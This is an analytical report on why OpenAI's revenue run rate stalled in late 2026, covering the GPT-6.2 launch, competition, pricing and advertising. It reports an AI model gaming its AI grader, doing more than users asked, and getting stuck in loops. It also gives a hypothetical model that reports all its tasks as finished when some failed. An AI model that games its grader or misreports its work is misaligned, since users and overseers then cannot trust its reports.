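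An obvious weakness of the new measure is that it counts revenue rather than profit. A team that sold $100 million of AI services that cost $120 million to provide would still do well by it. Brockman partly addressed this by writing that revenue is also "driven by efficiency", as quoted in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026). He reasoned that OpenAI can devote more computing power to paying work if it uses that power more efficiently. That helps when computing power limits sales, but it doesn't stop teams from selling at a loss.

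## Did GPT-6.2 cause the stall?

GPT-6.2 probably didn't cause most of the stall. OpenAI released it on 17 November, so customers could use it for only the last two of the roughly nine weeks when the run rate was reportedly flat. Its poor reception may explain part of the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its forecast, but that is a separate question from why revenue stopped growing.

### The release

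OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's model for the "hardest projects" and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026), subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans can use both models in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, which takes on whole projects. Developers can also pay to use them through the API.

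API prices are per million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, compared the new prices with those of earlier models:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |

Astra's price for cached input, which is text the model has already processed, fell further, from $1 to $0.40. This makes agents much cheaper to run, since an agent that works for hours has to reread the same material many times.

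OpenAI mainly claimed that GPT-6.2 does better work for much less money. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also reported a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

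Companies choose which comparisons to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called OpenAI's first graph "comical" because it seems to show Fable at its most expensive setting for no good reason. But he accepted the general picture. On most of OpenAI's graphs, Anthropic's best scores are similar to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a far lower cost.

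OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on launch day that the new models were very smart but that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". He said OpenAI would prioritize this in its next releases. Chief executives rarely concede such a fault on launch day, and OpenAI already knew what at least one tester would say.

### What testers disliked

That tester was Theo Browne, a well-known developer. 袁心玥 reports that on launch day Browne published a long letter he had written to OpenAI during testing, with a title that means "Why I hate GPT-6.2 Astra". He called the release OpenAI's worst model launch ever, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

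Browne tests models on ts-rust, an attempt to rewrite TypeScript, a programming language for web software, in another language, Rust. He had already spent more than $300,000 worth of tokens on it with various models. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 worked on it for seven days and made no progress. According to Keverenge, the model spent days trying to improve the project and left it performing worse than before. Very few customers would give a model a job this hard, but OpenAI sells Astra for this kind of job, and a customer whose agent works for a week and makes things worse has wasted money even if the price per token is low.

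Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur and investor, was just as negative. 袁心玥 writes that Shumer had never given a model a bad review before and didn't want to write a full one this time. Shumer complained that GPT-6.2 was almost unusable for truly complex tasks. 凤凰网 leaves out "complex tasks", which makes the verdict sound much broader. Without a full review, there is less to check than in Browne's case.

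Shumer does not habitually criticize OpenAI, however. In September, Shumer wrote in *My GPT-6 Astra Review* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra "won me back" and recommended it to almost anyone as an everyday model. The review praised it for answering in plain English and understanding what the user intended. Testers found similar qualities lacking in its successor, GPT-6.2. According to Keverenge, they complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on assignments too early and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to understand.

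OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux responded that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before the launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. That may be true of some launch-day reviews, but it doesn't explain why Mowshowitz, writing ten days after the launch, still found mostly negative feedback.

凤凰网 also repeats a rumor that OpenAI's engineers had switched from Astra to Sol on Ultrafast, a high-speed option. This is less embarrassing than it sounds, because OpenAI said at the launch that many of its employees use Sol as their default model. Sol is a sensible default because it is fast and codes nearly as well as Astra for a fifth of the cost.

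### What it does well

Even Browne liked a lot about Astra. He wrote that it catches problems other models miss when reviewing work, writes much better code than before, is world-class at 3D and games, and occasionally finds a brilliant new solution. Forlini reported that he called its computer use, its ability to operate software through the screen as a person would, "nuts" in a good way. He still didn't recommend it for coding over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), a more favorable hands-on review, found the wave of criticism somewhat unfair, but added that the smartest model isn't necessarily the most usable one.

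OpenAI believes Astra is the world's best model for scientists. According to company figures reported by Newsroom America, it scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 test, at less than a third of the cost. It also set a record on the Vals Science Index, which requires a model to interpret real biological data and work out by experiment how a simulated system behaves.

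GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that tests how efficiently a model picks up unfamiliar tasks. On the 25 public games it needed 64% fewer actions than the human baseline, 凤凰网 reports. The 100% came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on what it has already worked out. GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same result in September, as Willison noted at the time. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave the new standard score, as Mowshowitz quoted it:

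| Model | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |

So the perfect score was an improvement of a tenth of a point. The 7.6-point gain on the standard setup is a better measure of the new model's improvement. It's respectable for two and a half months, but smaller than the headlines suggested.

Other independent results vary a lot by subject. Mowshowitz reports that Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark where the previous record was 20%. It tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on the general index of the tester Artificial Analysis, except when Fable ran at its highest setting and led. It scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same tester's measure of coding agents and remained behind Fable 5.2, 袁心玥 writes.

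The coding result is the most relevant to revenue because Friar named coding products among the causes of the third quarter's enterprise growth. A company already using GPT-6 Astra for coding could switch to GPT-6.2 Astra and do about the same work for less money, which gave it little reason to spend more.

### How can a model score well and still be unpleasant to use?

In a typical benchmark, a model works alone on a precisely stated task, and the result is checked at the end, usually automatically. Office tasks are often vague, and the person who set the task has to follow what the model is doing, which takes time that costs more than the tokens. Most benchmarks don't measure how well a model handles vague tasks, how easy its work is to follow, or how much of the person's time it takes.

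Suppose a developer gives two models the same 20 tasks. Model A completes 15 and reliably reports which five it failed, and the developer needs five minutes to look at each failure. Model B completes 16 but describes all 20 as finished, in summaries that each take 15 minutes to decipher and check. Model B has the higher benchmark score, 80% to 75%, but the developer spends five hours checking its work, compared with 25 minutes for Model A's.

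Training can make this worse. Developers improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the attempts that are graded well, often by another AI. A model can then learn to produce what the grader scores highly, even when a person would want something else. Mowshowitz thinks this happened to Astra, leaving it very good at satisfying an AI grader but surprisingly bad at working out what the user wanted, so it often does more than the user asked for. He infers this from the model's behavior, since outsiders can't see how OpenAI trained it, but his explanation fits both the scores and the complaints.

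One of Astra's best results seems to conflict with this view. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave Astra 37.6% for alignment on a benchmark called GDPx, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz reports this score and still considers the model "pretty misaligned". Both can be right, because 37.6% is still a low score, and a model may have learned to ask permission where a test obviously calls for it but still stray from its instructions during a long coding project.

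### What the dates rule out

The two reported run rates, for the end of September and the end of November, are 61 days apart, and GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last 14 of those days. Fortune's headline says revenue growth stagnated "after" the model's debut, which gets the order wrong.

The Wall Street Journal's sources were more careful. They said the weak debut was a main reason customers had spent less than OpenAI expected. That could be true even if revenue had stopped growing long before the release, because OpenAI may have expected the new model to increase spending.

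But GPT-6.2 could explain most of the shortfall only if OpenAI had planned for an unusual growth path. On a steady path to the $70 billion that OpenAI had forecast for the end of December, the run rate should have reached about $59.5 billion by 17 November. If it was still $50 billion that day, $9.5 billion of the estimated $12.5 billion gap existed before the launch, and only about a quarter opened afterwards.

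Perhaps OpenAI planned for slow growth until the launch and a big jump after it. The run rate would have had to rise 20% in two weeks to get from, say, $52 billion in mid-November to $62.5 billion by the end of the month. The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September doesn't seem to have caused a comparable rise, although 袁心玥 describes that model as very popular.

Most of the third-quarter growth in OpenAI's run rate very likely came before GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September. The run rate rose from about $29 billion at the end of June to about $50 billion at the end of September. If the whole increase had come on launch day, OpenAI would have booked about $8.9 billion for the quarter, but it booked $10 billion. If the run rate instead rose steadily before the launch and steadily after it, it must have already reached about $44 billion by 3 September. It would then have grown by about $15 billion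 before the launch and about $6 billion, or 14%, in the four weeks after it. The inputs are rounded, so the $44 billion estimate could be wrong by a few billion.

The timing argument is limited because the press has reported only two data points. Revenue might have grown on schedule until the middle of November and then dropped because of GPT-6.2, but it would have had to fall 16% in two weeks, from $59.5 billion to $50 billion. Subscriptions can't fall that fast, because only about half of monthly subscribers reach a renewal date in any two-week period, and most people don't cancel a chatbot because of one disappointing update. So the loss would have to come from metered use, which would have to shrink by about a third. Customers who disliked GPT-6.2 could presumably have kept using GPT-6 Astra, as they had the week before.

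Friar's interview on 10 November is also weak evidence against a late collapse. On the steady plan, the run rate would have been about $58 billion by then, and Friar would have had reason to cite it because OpenAI was trying to raise money. She gave the September figure instead, though finance chiefs often stick to quarter-end figures.

How much GPT-6.2 could have affected the November run rate also depends on how OpenAI calculated it. If OpenAI multiplied the whole month's revenue by 12, more than half of the figure comes from sales before the launch. Even a 10% drop in sales from 17 November onwards would have lowered it by less than 5%.

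### What else changed around the end of September?

The stall began in or around October, so its causes should have begun around then too. Several things happened at about that time.

**Early enthusiasm for GPT-6 may have faded.** OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with unusual fanfare, and Brockman closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work (Franzen, 2026). Companies probably ran a lot of trials in September, paying double the previous flagship's list price (Yotta Labs, 2026). Some of that spending would stop once the trials ended. But if GPT-6 added at most about $6 billion, fading enthusiasm can explain only part of the stall. OpenAI had been growing by roughly 20% a month in July and August, before GPT-6 existed, and that growth seems to have disappeared as well.

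**OpenAI held back its next flagship.** GPT-6.1 Astra was due to replace GPT-6 Astra, but it failed an internal safety evaluation in late September, according to 凤凰网's *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had been the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown vulnerabilities and plan a chain of attacks without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 only in smaller versions, Sol and Terra, and customers waited almost eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra for a new top model.

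The dates fit well. A missing upgrade can stop customers from starting bigger projects and makes rivals' new models more attractive, although it doesn't take away revenue that a company already has. The missing upgrade may also have steered customers towards cheaper products. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as offering "near-Astra performance" at a lower cost. A developer who moved a job from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol paid 80% less for the same number of tokens.

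**OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work.** According to 袁心玥, the company wrote on 30 November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most powerful model in September so it could do safety research, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The statement flatters OpenAI, because losing sales to caution sounds better than losing them to a disappointing product. But OpenAI published it three days before the Journal's story, so it wasn't responding to that story.

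A pause in training normally hurts revenue only later, when the delayed model fails to arrive or arrives in a worse state. The pause can't explain why customers spent less than expected on existing products in October, unless it also delayed GPT-6.1. It could help explain why GPT-6.2 was still changing days before its release. If so, the pause and GPT-6.2 partly overlap as explanations for the stall.

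**OpenAI cut its prices.** On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and the still cheaper GPT-6 Luna at half the price of the models they replaced, according to Yotta Labs. OpenAI's metered revenue is roughly $17 billion to $23 billion a year. If half of that came from these tiers, and customers moved to the new models and used the same number of tokens, the run rate would fall by about $4 billion to $6 billion. Usage of these tiers would have to double to keep revenue level. Customers usually take a few weeks to move their software to a new model, so much of this effect would have come in October.

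GPT-6.2 continued the trend. A customer who moved a job from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra might pay less than a third as much for it. That customer's spending would fall unless they ran more than three times as many jobs. So GPT-6.2 could have reduced revenue in its first two weeks even if every customer had loved it.

袁心玥 cites estimates by the tracking site 06.ai that GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of spending on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers use many companies' models, in the week to 3 December. GPT-6 Astra had taken 23.9% at the same point after its release. The difference partly reflects customers rejecting the new model, but it also reflects the lower cost of using it. If developers had given GPT-6.2 Astra exactly the same work as its predecessor at a third of the cost, and all other spending had stayed the same, its share would have been only about 9.5%. On these assumptions,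 it got about 60% as much work as its predecessor for about a fifth of the spending. OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical, since they can change models more easily than almost anyone.

**Some customers may have left.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI halved the price of Sol. Opus 5.5 is a strong model and was priced much lower than Anthropic's flagship. Lower prices and departing customers would both reduce OpenAI's revenue from late September onwards, and the total run rate isn't enough to separate their effects.

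### Which figures would settle it?

OpenAI presumably has monthly revenue for each product and model. The explanations predict different things about it:

| Explanation | What monthly figures would show |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 drove customers away | The run rate rises until mid-November, then falls sharply |
| The forecast assumed a stronger launch | October is close to plan, and the gap opens in late November |
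| Enthusiasm for GPT-6 faded | Use of GPT-6 Astra peaks around the end of September, then falls, mostly among customers who had just started using it |
| Customers lacked a new flagship | Existing customers spend about as much as before, but few start larger projects until mid-November |
| The September pause slowed OpenAI down | Little changes in October, and later models arrive late |
| Prices fell | Customers use more tokens, but OpenAI earns less on each |
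| Customers left for competitors | Tokens and revenue both fall at particular companies, and cancellations rise |

October's run rate would be the most useful number. If it was about $50 billion, GPT-6.2 had nothing to do with the first half of the stall. If it was $55 billion or more, the Journal's sources were right to blame the launch so heavily, and the timing argument fails.

OpenAI's month-by-month revenue forecast from September would show how much growth it expected from a new flagship and when, and whether it was counting on GPT-6.1 Astra. If it was, OpenAI probably fell behind in October because of a safety decision, and GPT-6.2 then failed to make up the shortfall.

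Outsiders can't tell how much of the stall came from price cuts and how much from lost customers unless OpenAI publishes the number of tokens it sold as well as its revenue. If customers were using twice as many tokens at half the price, revenue could start growing again in 2027 as soon as prices stop falling. If they were using fewer tokens at half the price, OpenAI has a much more serious problem, which making its models nicer to work with might not solve.

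## Are customers spending their money with OpenAI's competitors?

Some customers probably are. Anthropic added about $10 billion to its annualized revenue in October, the first month of OpenAI's stall, and developers can move API work from one company to another within days. But no published data track individual customers from OpenAI to a competitor, so the amount OpenAI lost this way is uncertain.

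### Anthropic's growth

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's revenue than about OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before its November IPO. It released its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth was 47%, about the same as OpenAI's.

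The quarterly totals hide a slowdown at Anthropic during the summer and a recovery in October. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) gives the run rate for July, and 袁心玥 gives the two later figures:

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of July | $65 billion | not reported |
| End of September | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | not reported |
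| End of November | not reported | about $50 billion |

Anthropic grew by about 4.5% a month in August and September, while OpenAI grew by almost 20% a month. In October, Anthropic grew by 14%. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) wrote that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter partly because GPT-6 Astra was impressive and people disliked several of Anthropic's own models. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. It did in October, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure for November. Anthropic has also warned investors that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

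A small part of the jump in October may come from the month having one more day than September. Anthropic probably calculates its run rate by multiplying each month's revenue by 12. Run rates of $65 billion in July and $71 billion in September would then mean monthly revenue of $5.4 billion and $5.9 billion, leaving $5.6 billion of third-quarter revenue for August, which fits a steady rise. With this method, an extra day of usage would raise October's run rate by up to 3%, or $2.4 billion. The other $7.6 billion or more would be real growth.

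Anthropic's numbers also need adjusting because it reports partner sales gross. Without the partners' cut, its revenue is about 8% lower:

| | Anthropic, as reported | Anthropic, estimated net | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | $15.6 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion | $75 billion | $50 billion |

The 8% adjustment is based on last year's split between direct and partner sales, so it could be larger now. But even if every Anthropic sale went through a partner that kept 16%, the net run rate would be $68 billion. The adjustment also makes little difference to the October growth rate, unless the share of partner sales changed suddenly.

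### Anthropic's customers and Claude Code

袁心玥 writes that more than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic over $1 million in the 12 months to September, including about 250 who paid over $10 million. According to the research firm Sacra, customers spending at least $100,000 produced 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the same period, and the five largest customers produced about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Those five spent about $3.6 billion in the third quarter.

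With customers that large, the run rate can rise by $10 billion without many companies changing supplier. The rise amounts to about $830 million in extra monthly revenue, which the five largest customers could have produced on their own by spending 70% more, though nothing suggests that they did.

Coding is the main reason one customer can spend so much. People with a corporate Claude account who didn't use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month each. OpenAI's Codex competes for the same developers, and coding had helped drive OpenAI's growth in the third quarter.

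### Releases and price cuts from September to November

OpenAI had the best offer on the market for less than three weeks in September. Except for the prices of OpenAI's own models and the price cut for Fable 5.1, which comes from 机器之心's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), the details here are from 袁心玥:

| Date | Model | Price and position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's flagship, with a 75% cut in the price of reading cached text |
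| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Nearly as good as Fable 5.1 on most tasks, at 40% of its API price |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google's return to the frontier, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | More capable than Fable 5.1 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 |
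| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google's next frontier model |

GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index and cost 40% as much per task. Nineteen days later, Opus 5.5 offered work of similar quality at 40% of Fable 5.1's price per token. If Opus 5.5 uses about as many tokens per task as Fable 5.1, it costs about the same per task as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had lost its price advantage at the top of the market before the end of September, when its run rate reportedly stopped rising.

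Gemini 4 Argon made OpenAI's flagship look more expensive. A job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens cost $150 on GPT-6 Astra and $30 on Argon. OpenAI also sold GPT-6 Sol at Argon's price, but Sol wasn't its flagship. GPT-6.2 Astra lowered the list price of that job only to $120, though it also needs fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra for many tasks. Amazon released Ergo in December, too late to affect the November run rate.

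### How a cheaper model takes revenue

To switch to another company's model, a customer changes the model name in its API requests, the address that receives them and the account that pays for them. Testing takes longer. A careful company reruns past jobs on the new model, compares the results, rewrites some instructions and moves a small part of its traffic before the rest. If the new model is cheaper and about as good, companies with large bills, such as those that run agents all day, quickly recover the cost of this work.

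Suppose a company pays OpenAI $1 per task for 100,000 tasks a month, and a competitor starts offering the same quality for 50 cents:

| What happens | OpenAI receives | Competitor receives |
|---|---|---|
| The company changes nothing | $100,000 | $0 |
| It moves 60% of its tasks | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| OpenAI matches the price and keeps every task | $50,000 | $0 |
| OpenAI matches the price and the company doubles its tasks | $100,000 | $0 |

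In the second row, OpenAI loses twice as much revenue as the competitor gains. In the third, it loses half the revenue it earned from a customer that stayed. So competition can stall OpenAI's revenue without much of the lost money going to other companies.

Open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves or rent cheaply, handle 19% of American companies' tokens but receive only 4% of spending on models, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. They cost $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. If companies had paid the closed-model price for all those tokens, their total spending on models would have been about 18% higher. That is an upper limit on the revenue closed models lost, since companies would have skipped some of the work at the higher price.

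Anthropic has also lost revenue to price cuts. Nolan reports that it told investors that price reductions and discounts had lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its Opus 5.5 model reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. SaaStr connects the third-quarter slowdown to Opus 5.5, but the model was on sale for only the last nine days of that quarter, so nearly all its effect must have come later. Anthropic's revenue rose faster than before in October, when the cheaper model was available all month, so its customers must have given it a lot more work.

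OpenAI and Anthropic both made their models cheaper to use on 22 September, but only Anthropic is known to have grown afterwards. This weakens the idea that price cuts alone stalled OpenAI's revenue growth.

### What happened on OpenRouter?

OpenRouter, the platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, provides the only public data that track these releases week by week.

Developers first shifted towards OpenAI. In the first week of September, OpenAI had about 65% of the tokens developers used on its and Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had about 35%, 机器之心 reports. OpenAI hadn't led in two and a half years. GPT-6 Astra launched in the middle of that week, so older models like GPT-5.6 Sol must have contributed to the shift.

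Developers then moved to Anthropic. According to 袁心玥, Opus 5.5 took 33.4% of spending on OpenRouter in its fourth week, around the middle of October, a larger share than GPT-6 Astra ever had. Google gained next. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on 30 November, developers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, though that result covers a single day.

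The tracking site 06.ai estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra had 5.9% of spending in early December, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release. GPT-6.2 Astra's lower cost per task explains only part of this gap. Some developers may have chosen Sol instead, in which case they would still be paying OpenAI. The 23.9% may also be too high. GPT-6 Astra reached that point on 19 September, when 机器之心 cited OpenRouter's own statistics to put the model at about 13% of companies' AI spending on the platform. 06.ai may count different customers or a different period, but its two figures are at least comparable with each other, so the decline is probably real.

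OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them. Their spending is weak evidence of what other customers are doing, such as an insurance company with a yearly contract for ChatGPT Enterprise, a developer who buys directly from OpenAI, or a ChatGPT subscriber. It is still useful as an early indicator, because OpenRouter's users can switch models in a day, while a large company might take months. For the same reason, their spending probably swings more than OpenAI's revenue does.

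OpenRouter is also small. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on corporate AI spending, puts agents' use of OpenRouter at 130.9 trillion tokens a week, or 80% of the platform's total. If every token cost $0.70 per million, the average for closed models, customers would spend about $6 billion a year through OpenRouter. GPT-6.2 Astra's 5.9% share would be worth about $350 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's run rate. The true amount is probably lower, since many OpenRouter users choose cheap open models.

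### Surveys and card payments

The most widely quoted estimate of market share, from Menlo Ventures, puts Anthropic at 55% of what companies spend on model APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) notes, and Menlo's website congratulates the company on its IPO, so it has an interest in making Anthropic look dominant.

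Menlo's estimate still doesn't look inflated compared with the companies' accounts. Its market shares put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 1.8 to 1. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and the enterprise half of OpenAI's revenue was about $5 billion. Even if 30% of Anthropic's revenue came from consumers, its lead among organizations would be more than 2 to 1. This is a rough check, because enterprise revenue includes seat subscriptions as well as API sales.

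The survey's dates are a bigger problem than the conflict of interest. Menlo based its estimates on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September, 岳 writes. The estimates therefore describe the market before OpenAI stalled. They also show OpenAI's share rising from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, cites the 55% as the position "today" and adds that the gap is widening. The gap did widen over the year to September, but the survey can't support a claim about the following two months.

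Payments through Ramp, an American provider of corporate cards and bill payment, offer an independent measure of AI adoption by businesses. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts a company as an adopter if it paid anything for AI during the month, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The index overrepresents startups and technology companies. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) notes that it also omits large enterprises that manage their spending through other providers.

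In a VentureBeat survey, however, 162 companies named their main platform for building AI agents in August, and far more named OpenAI's than Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The sample is small, and companies don't necessarily spend the most on the platform they build with.

| Measure | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
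| Share of corporate API spending (Menlo) | 8 to 26 September | 55% | 31% |
| Businesses that paid the company (Ramp) | September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| Share of spending on tokens (Ramp) | Week to 23 October | 60.5% | not given |
| Main agent platform (VentureBeat) | August | 11% | 33% |

Ramp's data show that OpenAI has nearly as many business customers as Anthropic and was gaining them faster in September, by 1.1 percentage points in a month against 0.25, but Anthropic gets most of the money. According to SaaStr, about 1% of companies account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the typical company in that top group spent $9,568 per employee, compared with about $16 at the median company. OpenAI could therefore gain hundreds of small customers and still lose revenue overall if one heavy user moved its agents elsewhere.

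Many companies pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid for some AI product. Since 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.5% paid both, or about 70% of OpenAI's customers in the sample. These companies can shift most of their work to Anthropic and still count as OpenAI customers if they keep one subscription.

### Consumers

ChatGPT still leads the consumer market, with 1.2 billion weekly users. Pejic writes that its lead is "shrinking dramatically" and that Google has the momentum because it can offer its Gemini models through search and smartphones. Pejic gives no figures, and the article is an outside author's opinion, so it is weak evidence that the decline is dramatic.

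Google could also gain share without taking anyone from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT grew from 1 billion users to 1.2 billion while a competitor grew from 500 million to 900 million, ChatGPT's lead would shrink from 500 million to 300 million. OpenAI's consumer revenue rose by 20% in the third quarter, and the company hasn't reported a fall in subscribers since.

Anthropic may be a more serious competitor for paying consumers than its reputation suggests. According to Sacra, about 40 million Anthropic customers spent less than $100,000 each in the year to September, and together they produced 26% of the company's revenue. That is about $9 billion, or $230 per customer. This average works out to $19 a month, which suggests that many of them are ordinary subscribers. But the group includes small businesses and may include people who paid for only a month or two, so it isn't comparable with ChatGPT's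 100 million current subscribers.

Pejic also argues that API data understate Google's position among businesses, because Google includes much of its AI in its office software and cloud services. A company that uses Gemini in its email may buy fewer ChatGPT seats, but neither Menlo's API shares nor OpenRouter's data would show this.

### Did Anthropic's growth come from OpenAI?

Anthropic's growth sped up at about the time OpenAI's stalled, and the extra revenue was about as large as OpenAI's apparent shortfall. If Anthropic had kept growing at its August and September pace, its run rate would have been about $74 billion at the end of October, $7 billion less than it reported. OpenAI would have been at about $56 billion by then if it had grown steadily toward its forecast of $70 billion for December. If it was still at $50 billion, it was $6 billion short.

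This could be a coincidence, since demand for AI may have recovered after a slow summer, a possibility Mowshowitz mentions. But a general recovery should have helped OpenAI too. Even if customers did switch, the amounts needn't match, because a new supplier often earns less from a task than the old one did.

Ramp's October data are the best sign that Anthropic took spending from other AI companies. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that businesses in Ramp's sample spent only 1.65% more on AI in October than in September. For example, if $60 of every $100 they spent in September went to Anthropic, and that amount grew by 14%, as Anthropic's overall run rate did, then Anthropic received $68.40 of the $101.65 they spent in October. Their spending with other companies would have fallen from $40 to $33.25, or about 17%. But Anthropic's growth may have come mostly from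 large enterprises that Ramp doesn't cover, in which case the other companies needn't have lost anything. Ramp's total also includes AI products that don't compete with OpenAI's.

Anthropic's growth over the past year came mainly from customers it already had. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue in the third quarter was 12 times that of a year earlier, so existing customers accounted for roughly three-quarters of it. Companies that cancelled with OpenAI and signed up with Anthropic during the year therefore can't be the main source of Anthropic's growth, though many existing customers presumably paid OpenAI too and could have moved work from OpenAI to Anthropic.

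OpenAI probably lost new work more than it lost customers. A company that had tried GPT-6 Astra in September and wanted to expand in October could choose Opus 5.5, or later Argon, without cancelling anything. OpenAI would keep the customer and roughly the same revenue, while the growth it had planned on went to Anthropic or Google. This would fit a flat run rate better than mass departures, which should have made revenue fall. It would also be easier to reverse, because businesses had moved towards OpenAI over the summer when it had the better offer and could do so again after its next good release.

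## How much can advertising in ChatGPT add?

Advertising can add very little to OpenAI's revenue in the next few months. The highest figure the company has given for advertising is $3 billion a year, and it comes from one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Even that would be only 6% of the $50 billion run rate. Advertising could become a large business by the end of the decade, but it would have to grow to about six times its present size to close the gap to OpenAI's internal outlook.

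### How the ads work

OpenAI began showing ads to American users in February 2026, after years of swearing off advertising, as Semafor noted. The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026). At launch, only logged-in adults saw them (*ChatGPT Shows Ads*, DeepLearning.AI).

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to help choose a family tent and later mentions that it has to fit in a small car. A language model uses the conversation to infer what the person wants, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers and shows the winning ad (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system may also draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*,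 2026). The ad carries a label and appears separately from the answer.

In most campaigns, advertisers either pay for each click or bid for a result, such as a purchase. OpenAI can find out whether a click led to a purchase through a "pixel", a piece of code that advertisers put on their websites, or through an interface that lets advertisers' servers report sales.

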